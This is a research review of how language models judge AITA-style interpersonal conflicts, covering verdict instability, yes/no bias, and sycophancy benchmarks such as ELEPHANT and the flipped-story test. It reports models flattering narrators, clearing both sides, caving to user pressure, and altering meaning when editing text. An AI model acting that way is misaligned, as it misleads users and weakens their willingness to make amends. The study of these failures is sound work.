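| Model | Trivial edits | Inserted sentences | Changes of viewpoint | Original posts on which three runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
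| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the flips after trivial edits are largely noise. But the last column overstates the noise, since it counts a post if any of the three runs differed, while a flip compares one new verdict with the most common of three. Suppose a model gives its usual verdict on a post 95% of the time and one other verdict the rest of the time. Three runs will disagree 14% of the time, but a new run will differ from the majority only about 6% of the time. For a model that varies between two verdicts, the rate at which a new run differs is always between a third and two-thirds of the rate at which three runs disagree. Noise therefore probably accounts for about 3 to 6 percentage points of the 7.5%, so trivial edits may cause a few flips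 themselves, though changes of viewpoint clearly cause more.

Flips were most common on posts where the model was already unsure. The researchers asked each model about 200 posts 15 times and computed the normalized entropy of its verdicts:

NE = −(Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ) / log 5,

where *p*ₖ is the share of answers that gave verdict *k*. The result is 0 if all 15 answers are the same and 1 if the five verdicts are equally common. A model that answers NTA ten times and NAH five times scores about 0.4. Verdicts on such posts were about twice as likely to flip as verdicts on posts that scored 0.05.

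NTA appears to have been the most stable verdict. It had the lowest reported flip rate, 8.9%, and also changed least when the researchers varied their instructions. It is harder to say which verdict was the least stable, because the paper's flip rates are inconsistent. The paper gives the rate for NAH, the no-fault verdict, as 30.2% in one passage and 54.0% in others, and its tables don't show which is right. The rates for the other verdicts conflict with the overall flip rate of 12.4%. Since NTA made up 55.6% of baseline verdicts, the rest can have flipped only about 17% of the time on average, yet the paper reports 29.8% for YTA and 50.6% for ESH. These figures must come from some other calculation or contain an error.

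Models rarely say that the evidence doesn't settle a close case, even though that may be the best answer. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 24 short accounts of ambiguous behaviour, such as a supervisor turning cold for no stated reason, to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash. Only 9 of the 72 replies left the question open. Many others used words like "maybe" but still favoured one reading, or gave advice that made sense only if that reading was right.

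Yuan and colleagues also compared first-person and third-person accounts. The models built on the suggested reading in 13 of 36 replies to first-person accounts and 7 of 36 replies to third-person ones. Chance could easily produce that gap, the accounts were comparable but not identical, and a single researcher coded every reply. The study provides stronger evidence that models settle open questions than that the narrator's position affects their replies.

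### What the viewpoint rewrites changed

The 24.3% flip rate is weak evidence that models judge "I" differently from "she". AITA posts are already in the first person, so one of the two viewpoint rewrites didn't change the grammatical person. It mainly removed references to the forum and reworded the question, yet 21.3% of verdicts flipped. The third-person rewrite raised this by only six percentage points.

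The instructions to the models changed too. For the original posts, the instructions included the forum's name, and the models had to decide whether the poster was "the asshole". For the first-person rewrites, they had to decide who was at fault. These questions differ because someone who makes a thoughtless remark can be at fault without being an asshole. For the third-person versions, the models had to decide whether the main person was "the asshole" but answer with labels about fault. A model could therefore answer each question sensibly and still appear to have changed its judgment of the story.

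The direction of the flips fits this explanation, since the viewpoint rewrites shifted the models from blaming one party alone toward blaming everyone or no one. Saying that two people share the fault for a quarrel seems easier than calling both assholes. Naming the forum may also have led models to predict how its users would vote instead of judging for themselves.

The third-person rewrite also hid the narrator's stake in the verdict, and Gemini had to use neutral language, which would have removed some of the narrator's anger or distress. The 24.3% reflects all these changes together, and the wording of the question may account for much of it. To isolate the effect of grammatical person, researchers would have to change only the pronouns and ask the same question about both versions.

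### The form of the question

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the question while keeping the story the same. They sampled 1,200 texts, 100 originals and 100 of each rewrite, chosen so that GPT-4.1's verdicts were split equally among YTA, NTA, ESH and NAH. Close cases are more common in this sample than on the forum, so its flip rates are probably higher than for ordinary posts.

When the models had to explain themselves before giving a verdict, 22.8% of their verdicts on the original posts changed. Moving the instructions to the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation, changed 22.5% of them. That move changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's.

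In another version, the models received the post without instructions and gave free-form advice, which another model sorted into verdicts. Judgements that the narrator alone was at fault fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of replies gave no verdict. The sorting was imperfect, and the sorting model chose "no verdict" more readily than people did. But even if all the "no verdict" replies had blamed the narrator alone, the share would have reached only about 30%. So the fall seems real, although the 38.2% figure comes from the balanced sample and would be lower for ordinary posts.

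The 55% flip rate for free-form advice is less reliable because two people who sorted the same replies into the five verdicts agreed only about two-thirds of the time. Even consistent advice would sometimes have seemed to flip.

A chatbot is less likely to tell Nina she was wrong if she just pastes in her story than if she asks it to choose a verdict. Tests that force a choice may therefore make models look more critical than users find them. The difference may come from whether she asks for a decision, rather than from the model's freedom to answer in prose. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked models to state a decision in their own words, and 97.5% of the answers committed to one. But Huang used standard moral dilemmas, which have no upset narrator for the model to comfort.

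A model's verdict also depends on whether "yes" means approval or disapproval. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave people and models the same dilemmas. The models usually endorsed doing nothing over acting, and this omission bias was stronger than in people. In a second study with 490 people, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased, while people did not. Such a model might say "no" both when asked whether Nina was wrong to leave and when asked whether it was all right for her to leave.

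Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to whether the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)".

Huang's study shows that newer models have related problems. It covers ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and about 1.35 million answers. To separate a model's opinion from its attraction to a word, Huang asks each question in two forms. Let *p*₊ be the probability that the model endorses an act when "yes" is the endorsing answer, and *p*₋ the probability when "no" is. Then

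opinion = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1 and pull toward "yes" = *p*₊ − *p*₋.

Suppose a model is asked about Clara's question at dinner. It says "yes" 30% of the time when asked if it approves, and "no" 90% of the time when asked if it opposes the question. Its opinion is 0.2, slightly in Clara's favour, and its pull toward "yes" is −0.6, meaning it tends to answer "no" either way. A researcher who asked only whether it approves would think the model was against her.

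Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a combined bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. Most of it (−0.70) was a bias toward the word "no", and the rest came from the order of the options. GPT-5.6 Luna seemed almost unbiased on this test, at −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, Luna had a bias of 0.42 toward agreeing with whatever the question proposed. Asking the question both ways and checking for contradictions would have missed this bias.

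Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found little sign that models that reason at length before answering are steadier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three formats with instructions in 67.8% of cases without extended reasoning and 69.2% with it. For DeepSeek, the figures were 58.6% for V3 and 61.3% for its reasoning version, R1. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 78.4%, compared with 58.9% for GPT-4.1, but those two models differ in more than reasoning.

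Huang's results are more encouraging. Reasoning brought Sonnet 4.5's combined pull 0.70 closer to zero, and all of Opus 5's biases were small at its maximum setting. In other models, reasoning reduced one bias but not another.

A model whose verdicts depend less on format may still accept the user's framing. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that learned from its own scoring of moral arguments. After this training, reversing the order of the options flipped 6.6% of its verdicts on ambiguous scenarios, down from 14.3%. Yet the share of its replies that accepted the user's framing rose from 5.2% to 7.5%.

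### Narrators who defend themselves

The sentences that Gemini inserted didn't always have the intended effect. When narrators said that other people blamed them, judgements against them rose by 4.3 percentage points, the largest shift from any insertion. But when narrators claimed to have done nothing wrong, judgements against them also rose, by 1.9 points.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva illustrate this with a man whose girlfriend gets severe anxiety from caffeine. When she asked him for a cup of Earl Grey, he asked if she was sure and tried to change her mind, and she felt judged. He ended his post by asking whether he was wrong to question her decision. Three of the four models blamed no one, and the other blamed the girlfriend. The rewrite replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Those three models then blamed him, and Claude called his behaviour "paternalistic".

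The researchers suggest that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. This is plausible, but the models may have reacted to missing regret, which can be evidence about a person's attitude. When Gemini rewrote the stories, it was told to delete any statement that contradicted the claim of innocence, such as "I probably overreacted". In another example, it deleted "I felt bad for blowing up". The man in the tea story originally doubted himself, but after the edit he seems sure that he is entitled to steer his girlfriend's choices. A better test would add the claim of innocence without deleting anything, and delete the regret separately.

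Simulated trials gave a similar result. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, used GPT-5.4 to write 500 disputed criminal cases and asked 20 models to judge them as jurors, with and without a statement from the defendant. Fifteen of the models gave harsher verdicts on average with the statement. Claude Opus 4.6 became harsher in 13.7% of decisions and more lenient in 7.9%, while GPT-5.5 shifted almost equally often in each direction. For every model, at least two-thirds of decisions stayed the same.

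These statements often included remorse, so remorse doesn't always help. But they could also contain admissions. In Wu's example, a woman accused of stabbing her partner says he came at her with a bottle and she reacted. A juror who had doubted that she stabbed him would then have good reason to judge her more harshly.

In *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user told 100 AITA stories piece by piece, either neutrally, with self-blame, or with grievances and justifications. Seven older open models argued against the narrator's self-blame in 6% to 20% of turns when the narrator conceded fault, compared with at most 5% otherwise.

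Samanta and colleagues report that attitude had no clear effect on the final verdict, but their measure could have missed one. They averaged the models' errors over equal numbers of guilty and innocent narrators. If self-blame made a model harsher on everyone, it would make more errors on innocent narrators and fewer on guilty ones, and the average might not change.

The emotion surrounding a case can also change a model's verdict. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that inducing positive emotions made seven models judge acts as more acceptable, and negative emotions did the opposite. The effect reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no judgements but was weaker in more capable models.

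A model has some reason to treat support and blame differently when a narrator reports other people's opinions. Nina's friends have probably heard only her side, so their support is weaker evidence about who was right than their blame would be. Consistent with this, inserted sentences that reported blame flipped slightly more verdicts than those that reported support.

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, are more critical of how models use such reports. They told nine older models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. On factual questions, the models followed the claim more often when it was correct. On moral questions from the ETHICS dataset, strong claims changed about 37% of answers whether they agreed or disagreed with the dataset's label.

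Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad. But before any pressure, the models agreed with the moral labels only 50.3% of the time, which is no better than chance. If a model's own judgement is unrelated to the labels, it has no way to favour claims that match them. The study does show that simply reporting a consensus can change many moral answers, although GPT-4o changed only about 14% of its answers.

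A party's status can affect how much their evidence counts. In *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict*, Lee (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on a dispute in which a student and a professor each say the other struck first. One has a bruised face and a medical report, and the other claims a broken foot but has no documents. The report helped the student when the student had it, but its effect was less consistent when the professor had it. Lee always paired the report with the bruise, so the visible injury may explain some of the result.

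### Changes that should alter the verdict

These flip rates don't show that models are easier to sway than people. Most of the human experiments measured only the net change between two groups, while a flip rate counts every change in either direction. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that people also reverse some of their verdicts when they judge an almost identical dilemma a second time. A fair comparison would require people to judge the same rewritten posts as the models, with the same five labels.

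A low flip rate isn't always good, because a model that ignored the story and always answered NTA would never flip. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested whether models notice small changes in wording that alter the facts. They took 30 short moral scenarios and changed a few words, or sometimes a single letter. In one, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". 374 people rated either the original or the changed versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

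People's average ratings moved by 2.20 points per scenario, but GPT-4o-mini's moved by only 0.42. It rated shaming the elder at −3.90 and shaving him at −3.82, while people's ratings went from −2.94 to 0.48. Llama 3.1's ratings moved by 1.18 points. Those of Centaur, a version of Llama trained on millions of human responses from psychology experiments, moved by 1.25, only slightly closer to the human figure.

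All of these models are now old, and some of the changed scenarios are so strange that a model might take them for typing errors, such as one in which someone closes an elevator door on "an elderly mosquito". But the instructions warned that odd wording was intentional, and some of the failures involved ordinary sentences. People approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.60) and disapproved of one to release rightfully convicted prisoners (−1.35), while GPT-4o-mini rated the two almost the same (3.86 and 3.81).

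## How models side with the person who tells the story

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed how a narrator told a story but kept the same narrator. If Nina asks a chatbot about the wedding dinner and it says she wasn't at fault, she still doesn't know what it would have told Clara.

### Protecting the user's self-image

Most research on sycophancy in language models has measured whether they agree with a user's explicit claims, such as that Nice is the capital of France. This doesn't cover Nina, who asks only whether she was wrong to leave and makes no claim that anyone could look up. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies social sycophancy, a model's excessive protection of the user's self-image. The paper borrows from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who used "face" to mean the image of themselves that people want others to accept. A model can protect Nina's face by affirming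 her or by avoiding criticism she ought to hear.

The ELEPHANT benchmark measures, among other things, how often a model validates the user's feelings or views, hedges instead of giving clear guidance, and accepts the user's assumptions without question. On 3,027 requests for advice, 11 models validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. The models hedged in 84% of replies (21% for people) and accepted the user's assumptions in 88% (60% for people).

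### The flipped-story test

A model that sides with a user whom most people would blame may be flattering the user, or it may just have unusual moral standards. To tell which, Cheng and colleagues ask the model about each conflict twice, once from each person's side. A model with a consistent standard, however odd, should blame the same person both times. The researchers call it moral sycophancy when a model clears the narrator in both versions.

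The test started with 2,000 AITA posts that the crowd had labelled NTA ("not the asshole"). GPT-4o removed those in which the other party wasn't clearly in the wrong, then rewrote the rest from that party's side, which left 1,591 pairs of stories. The models had to answer each story with only NTA or YTA ("you're the asshole"). A model's score is the share of pairs in which it answers NTA to both versions.

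*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) gives an example of one conflict told from both sides. A 15-year-old asks whether it was wrong to get mad at their mother for leaving "to get drinks at a sports bar" without making dinner. In the flipped story, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go out for "a much-needed night with my coworkers" without making dinner for the teenager and a cousin. The answer to both was NTA ("not the asshole").

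A model could clear both of them because they ask about different acts. The teenager asks about getting angry, and the mother asks about going out. The mother's evening also sounds better in her version, which GPT-4o wrote because the real mother never posted.

On average, the 11 models cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so least often, at 15%, followed by GPT-5 at 22% and GPT-4o at 40%. Most of the open models cleared both in more than 60% of pairs, and a small Llama model had the highest rate, at 68%.

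### Apps and developer access

Researchers usually test models through an API, which lets a program send text to a model. Most of the public uses apps instead, where the company may add its own instructions, safety filters and memory. Klem and Peters gave 1,000 of the pairs to four newer models through both the API and the apps. In the apps, they asked every question three times, each in a new conversation. The table shows how often each model cleared both narrators.

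| Model | Developer access | App |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

DeepSeek clears both sides four times as often as ChatGPT when tested through developer access, but about equally often in the apps, which the researchers tested in April and May 2026. A review that Klem and Peters cite found that 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy relied mainly on developer access, so published rates may not reflect what ordinary users see.

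Random variation can't explain gaps this large. In 91.4% of cases in the apps, all three runs agreed on whether the model had cleared both narrators. Through developer access, DeepSeek cleared both narrators even more often, at 88.9%, when the researchers turned its randomness down to the minimum.

The cause of these differences is less clear. The companies may have instructed the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps to be warmer, though the study can't show this. Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's app may reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony, which consistent judgements could support. But the same Chinese company provides both channels, so culture alone can't explain why they differ.

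The apps' replies also tended to be gentler on 1,000 posts whose narrators the crowd had blamed. ChatGPT accepted the narrator's framing in 62.8% of replies through developer access and 92.7% in its app. Claude's replies were indirect 33.1% of the time through developer access and 64.3% in its app. GPT-4o scored these replies, so the figures are less reliable than those from the flipped-story test, which only involves counting labels. In a sample of 100 replies, GPT-4o marked 53 as accepting the narrator's framing, while two human raters marked 31 and 36.

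### Can it be right to clear both narrators?

If exactly one sister was at fault, a model that clears both is wrong about one of them. But the model reads Nina's account in one conversation and Clara's in another, so it judges them on different evidence. If Nina leaves out the loan and Clara leaves out the other guests, both verdicts may be reasonable.

Human readers could fail the test for the same reason. In the earlier example, where both sisters post about the dinner, 80% of voters clear Nina and 75% clear Clara. If we pick one voter at random from each thread, the chance that both clear their narrator is 0.80 × 0.75, or 60%. That is higher than the models' average of 48%, even though the voters have no wish to please either sister.

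The forced choice makes the result harder to interpret. A model that would normally answer NAH (no one at fault) has to answer NTA to both stories, which the benchmark counts as sycophancy. A model that would normally answer ESH (everyone at fault) has to answer YTA to both, which the benchmark doesn't count. Models also can't answer INFO, even if that is the best response to a one-sided account. The teenager and the mother could well be an NAH case, because a 15-year-old can reasonably be annoyed about dinner and a parent can reasonably want a night out.

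A model could also get a bad score if its verdicts had nothing to do with the stories. If it answered NTA at random 70% of the time, it would clear both narrators in 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7). Researchers can check for this by comparing verdicts on the original and flipped stories. A random model would blame narrators who did wrong as often as those who didn't, but a model whose verdicts depend on the stories should blame the wrongdoers more often.

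The flipped stories have flaws too. GPT-4o was instructed to replace "Am I the asshole" with "Is this person the asshole for doing this to me?" That question is about the original narrator, so a consistent model would answer NTA both times. In the published examples that include a question, GPT-4o instead made the new narrator ask about their own conduct, so the problem may affect few pairs.

Lost facts are a bigger problem. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week student project by Wang from early 2026, found that 52% of the flipped posts had lost important details. When Wang kept only the pairs in which the flipped post was faithful to the original, the measured sycophancy rate fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial. Wang also concluded from a model's written reasoning that the same pair of labels can result from different behaviours.

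Cheng and colleagues still have a reasonable case for their test. They chose conflicts in which the crowd had cleared one party and GPT-4o rated the other as clearly in the wrong, so there should be few true NAH cases. They argue that people would endorse only one side of such a conflict, whatever their norms. They also call their count conservative, because it leaves out replies that affirm the narrator without saying NTA. The forced choice can't fully explain the result, because when the models replied freely, they validated both narrators in 60% of pairs and accepted both narrators' framing in 76%.

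Nina can't tell from one reply whether the model would have said the same to Clara. If both sisters come away sure they were right, it makes little difference to their quarrel whether the model flattered them or made an honest mistake. A careful adviser who had heard only Nina's side would at least tell her that they hadn't heard Clara's.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that the test measures sycophancy. Naveed and Fain gave all 1,591 pairs to GPT-5.4-mini under four conditions. The model had either no special instructions or instructions to be objective, to be supportive while gently raising concerns, or to put agreement and validation above accuracy.

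| Persona in Naveed and Fain | Pairs in which the model cleared both narrators |
|---|---|
| Objective | 19.4% |
| No special instructions | 24.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 40.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 62.7% |

The stories were the same in every condition, so differences in evidence can't explain why the rate rose from 24.6% to 62.7%. The gap between DeepSeek's two channels supports the same conclusion. The objective persona still cleared both sides in nearly a fifth of pairs. Some of that may be sycophancy that remained despite the instructions, and some may be a fair response to two different accounts or to a forced choice.

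The test is therefore more useful for comparing models on the same pairs than for measuring how sycophantic any one model is. But if one party in each pair was at fault, a model that clears both sides in 48% of pairs must be wrong in at least 24% of its verdicts, even if each verdict was reasonable.

Human judges could settle much of this. AITA users never voted on the flipped stories, so the forum's verdicts can't show how people would judge them. Researchers could give the original stories to one group, the flipped stories to a second and both versions to a third, and let everyone use all five labels. If the third group often chose NAH for a pair, it would be a poor test of sycophancy. If the first two groups cleared both narrators about as often as the models do, the models would be no more swayed by a one-sided account than people are. If those two groups consistently blamed the same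 person, the models' failure would be much harder to excuse.

People who have read both versions would probably endorse only one side in most of these pairs, as Cheng and colleagues expect. That assumption is less safe for people who have read only one version. In the experiments by Brenner and colleagues, students who heard only one side of a lawsuit leaned towards it even after repeated reminders that another side existed.

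### Warmth and agreement

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, object that ELEPHANT's measures of tone can count warranted warmth as a failure. Suppose a model tells Nina that it must have been humiliating to be asked about money in front of other guests, but that she broke her promise and owes Clara an apology. ELEPHANT could mark this reply as sycophantic because it validates her feelings, even though it also tells her she was wrong.

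The FIGS benchmark uses one scale to measure whether a model's judgements follow the evidence, and another to measure whether it acknowledges what the user has shared without exaggerating or dismissing it. In each of the 500 invented scenarios, a second model plays a user who sends five messages and often presses for a favourable answer. A third model then scores the conversation.

Eight recent models, given no special instructions, failed between 26.2% (Grok 4.6) and 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the scenarios that tested for sycophancy. They most often failed by abandoning a well-supported position because the user insisted. About 94% of the failures came after the first reply, so a benchmark of single replies, such as ELEPHANT, would miss most of them. Coldness was rare except in Grok 4.6, which failed to respond properly to the user's feelings or choices in 26.4% of the relevant scenarios.

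Pulipaka and colleagues warn that a benchmark that penalizes warmth could push developers towards cold, dismissive models, and their results make this a realistic worry. When they told Gemini to put accuracy first, its sycophancy failures fell to 7.4%, but its failures to acknowledge the user rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, which a test of sycophancy alone would have missed.

Cheng and colleagues accept that validation and indirectness are sometimes appropriate, which is one reason they compare models with people. But people who answer strangers online can be blunt, so their replies may set an unusually low standard for warmth. This problem matters much less for the flipped-story test, where the model gives only a label and the warmth of its wording isn't measured.

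### What affirmation does to the person who asks

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, an overlapping team (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how sycophantic replies affect people. They first gave 11 models 2,000 AITA posts whose narrators the crowd had blamed. On average, the models affirmed the narrator's actions in 51% of cases. The models and the crowd had read the same accounts, so different evidence can't explain the disagreement.

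The comparison somewhat understates how often people side with the narrator. The researchers selected posts whose narrators the crowd had condemned, so the human rate of affirmation is 0% by design. A new group of readers would probably have cleared a few of those narrators. The researchers report that their finding holds with other baselines, including the judgements of online workers.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the narrator in one of four conflicts adapted from AITA, where the crowd had blamed the narrator but GPT-4o had affirmed them. Participants read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions, without learning the crowd's verdict. In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model over eight rounds. Everyone then rated how far they were in the right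 and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologizing or changing their behaviour.

The table shows the difference that affirming replies made, compared with disapproving ones, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
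| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In relative terms, affirmation made participants feel 25% to 62% more in the right and 10% to 28% less willing to make amends. Neither a warm tone nor the supposed author made a significant difference to either result, although participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it. So labelling advice as AI-generated probably wouldn't protect people from its influence. Affirmation had a larger effect when participants saw the adviser as objective.

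Cheng and colleagues also examined letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Half of those who had received affirming replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others. This may be because affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Nina already says little about what Clara was thinking, and a reply that only affirms Nina adds nothing about it.

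These experiments are strong because the researchers assigned the replies at random and found the same pattern each time. But they compared affirmation only with disapproval, not with a neutral reply, so the results can't show how much of the difference came from affirmation making people surer of themselves and how much from disapproval making them doubt themselves. The researchers had considered neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval.

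The experiment with real conflicts is the most realistic but the hardest to interpret morally, because nobody knows which participants had been at fault. A disapproving model could pressure someone who was in the right into apologizing needlessly. The imagined conflicts avoid most of this problem because the crowd had already blamed the narrator. All three experiments measured people's views and intentions soon after the reply, so they can't show whether anyone's relationship suffered.

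### How ratings can reward affirmation

Participants liked the replies that made them less willing to apologize. Across the three experiments, they rated affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the affirming model more and were more willing to use it again, by 13% in the live conversations. Companies that train models on users' ratings or want users to come back therefore have some incentive to keep models affirming.

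Training can turn a small preference into a large change in behaviour. In a common method, developers give each reply a reward, set so that the difference between two rewards predicts which reply a rater will choose. If raters choose an affirming reply over a critical one 55% of the time, its reward is higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20. In the ideal case, training then multiplies the odds of the affirming reply by

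*e*^(0.20 / β),

where β controls how closely the model must stick to its original behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4. A model that affirmed users half the time before training would do so 88% of the time afterwards, even though raters had only a slight preference for it.

Real preference data contain differences of roughly this size. The *ELEPHANT* paper examined pairs of replies to 1,445 requests for advice, taken from three datasets that developers can use for training. Of the preferred replies, 38% validated the user and 58% were indirect, compared with 33% and 54% of the rejected replies. Preferred and rejected replies did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing, so ratings like these don't explain why models accept it so often. The comparison also can't show that raters preferred the validation itself, since validating replies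 may have been better in other ways.

Naveed and Fain found that people may penalize independence more than they reward extra flattery. Two hundred participants discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four personas. On average, they rated the objective persona 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. They were less satisfied with the objective persona than with the others. But neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the model without special instructions, perhaps because that model was already quite agreeable.

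These participants weren't asking about their own quarrels, where criticism would probably hurt more. The personas differed in tone as well as in how much they agreed, so some participants may have disliked the objective persona's manner rather than its disagreement. If so, a model that disagreed more kindly might lose fewer points.

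## Models as writers of framed stories

A narrator can also ask a model to write the story. Nina might ask a chatbot to improve her post before she publishes it. Someone who has never lent anyone money could ask for a post about a wedding and an unpaid loan, because such stories attract attention. Someone who wants to discourage people from lending to relatives could have a model tell the story as if it were their own experience.

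A post that a model has polished still describes a real event, though perhaps less accurately. If the model invented the post, a verdict has no real event to be right or wrong about. When a model writes a story to persuade, readers get a made-up life as evidence for a general claim.

### Polishing a real grievance

There is good evidence on how models change the style of personal stories. Van Nuenen (*Voice Under Revision*, 2026) gave 300 first-person accounts to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The accounts averaged 244 words and came from oral histories, Reddit forums other than AITA and similar collections. Each model rewrote each story under three instructions: to improve it, to rewrite it, and to improve it while keeping the author's voice and emotional tone.

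When the models tried to improve a story, they used 9% fewer first-person pronouns, 31% fewer contractions and 14% more emotion words on average. They added hindsight ("looking back") and abstract nouns ("situation"), and cut words like "because" and clauses about what people did or saw. Asking them to rewrite a story had much the same effect. Asking them to keep the author's voice made the changes in style about a third smaller, but they still added hindsight and removed causal words.

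A polished version of Nina's full account might look like this:

> In March, my sister Clara lent me $2,000, and I agreed to repay it by June. By her wedding in September, the debt was still outstanding, a source of quiet shame. At the dinner, Clara raised the matter in front of our whole table. A painful exchange followed, and I left before the speeches to spare her further distress. Looking back, I realize how heavily the situation was weighing on both of us. We have not spoken since.

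The rewritten story describes Nina's promise as an "understanding", doesn't say who started the argument, and omits the sentence about Clara staying until the end. The added hindsight makes Nina seem thoughtful, although she never said that the debt weighed on Clara.

This example is made up, and van Nuenen's study can't show how often models change facts this way. The study checked whether rewrites kept a story's meaning by comparing sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. The average similarity between a story and its rewrite was between 0.84 and 0.90, depending on the model, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. But a rewrite that dropped Nina's promise would probably still score high, because the rest of the story would match.

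Models can add to a narrator's motives. One narrator had messaged an unhappy stranger because they loved keeping people happy. Claude, though told to preserve the narrator's voice, turned this into a "deep, almost instinctive need" and added that "something inside me shifted". Readers on AITA could take such a sentence as evidence of the narrator's character, even though the model wrote it.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that light editing can also change what a text claims. They took 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, along with an expert's comments on each, and had three small commercial models revise them. The models changed the meaning significantly even when the instructions allowed only grammar edits. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed one student's claim, changing "the perks do not outweigh the persistent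 cons" to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The students made smaller and more varied changes when they revised their own essays.

In a separate experiment, the same researchers asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a model. People who let the model write much of the text took a neutral position nearly 70% more often. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to use the model, so people without a firm opinion may have relied on it more. If polishing has a similar effect on grievances, it could make Nina sound more balanced without telling readers anything new about Clara.

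Models also sometimes drop facts when they retell conflicts. GPT-4o did this in many of the flipped stories that Wang checked, though it had to switch sides as well as rewrite.

None of these studies asked readers to assign blame, so the effect of polishing on verdicts is unknown. Giorgi and colleagues' correlations from AITA suggest that using "I" less often would hurt Nina, but Xi and Singh's suggest that including fewer clauses about what she did would help her. No one has measured how many AITA narrators use a model this way, either. Some may have good reasons, such as limited English.

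### Inventing a conflict

People posted fake stories on AITA long before chatbots, but models have made them much quicker to write. The motives are mostly guesswork. Datomancer's *How much of Reddit is just AI slop* (2025), a personal blog post, speculates that posters may want to reuse the drama in TikTok videos or collect people's replies to train a model. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023) interviewed fifteen Reddit moderators about AI-written content. Their accounts are good evidence that the problem exists, but not of how common it is.

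AI detectors estimate whether a model produced the words, which is only indirect evidence of whether the event took place. A detector would miss a lie typed by hand, and might flag Nina's true story if she had polished it.

*Are You Getting Advice from a Human or Bot?*, from Originality.ai, a company that sells an AI detector, appears to give the only estimate of how many AITA posts are AI-written. The detector classified 12.54% of the 2023 sample as AI content, with a peak of 30% in November. But it also flagged 8% of the 2019 sample, three years before ChatGPT, and none from 2020 to 2022. People must have written nearly all the 2019 posts, so most of that 8% was probably error, and the large swings suggest small samples. If the detector also wrongly flagged 8% of human posts in 2023, and caught every AI-written one, the true share that year was about 5%.

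La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, studied 51 forums from 2022 to 2024, including r/AITAH, which is similar to AITA. They counted a text as machine-written only if their detector gave a confidence of at least 99%. The machine-written share of comments peaked at about 9% in any forum in any month, and roughly 2% of active users produced all the machine-written text. These estimates are deliberately low, and lowering the threshold to 95% doubled them.

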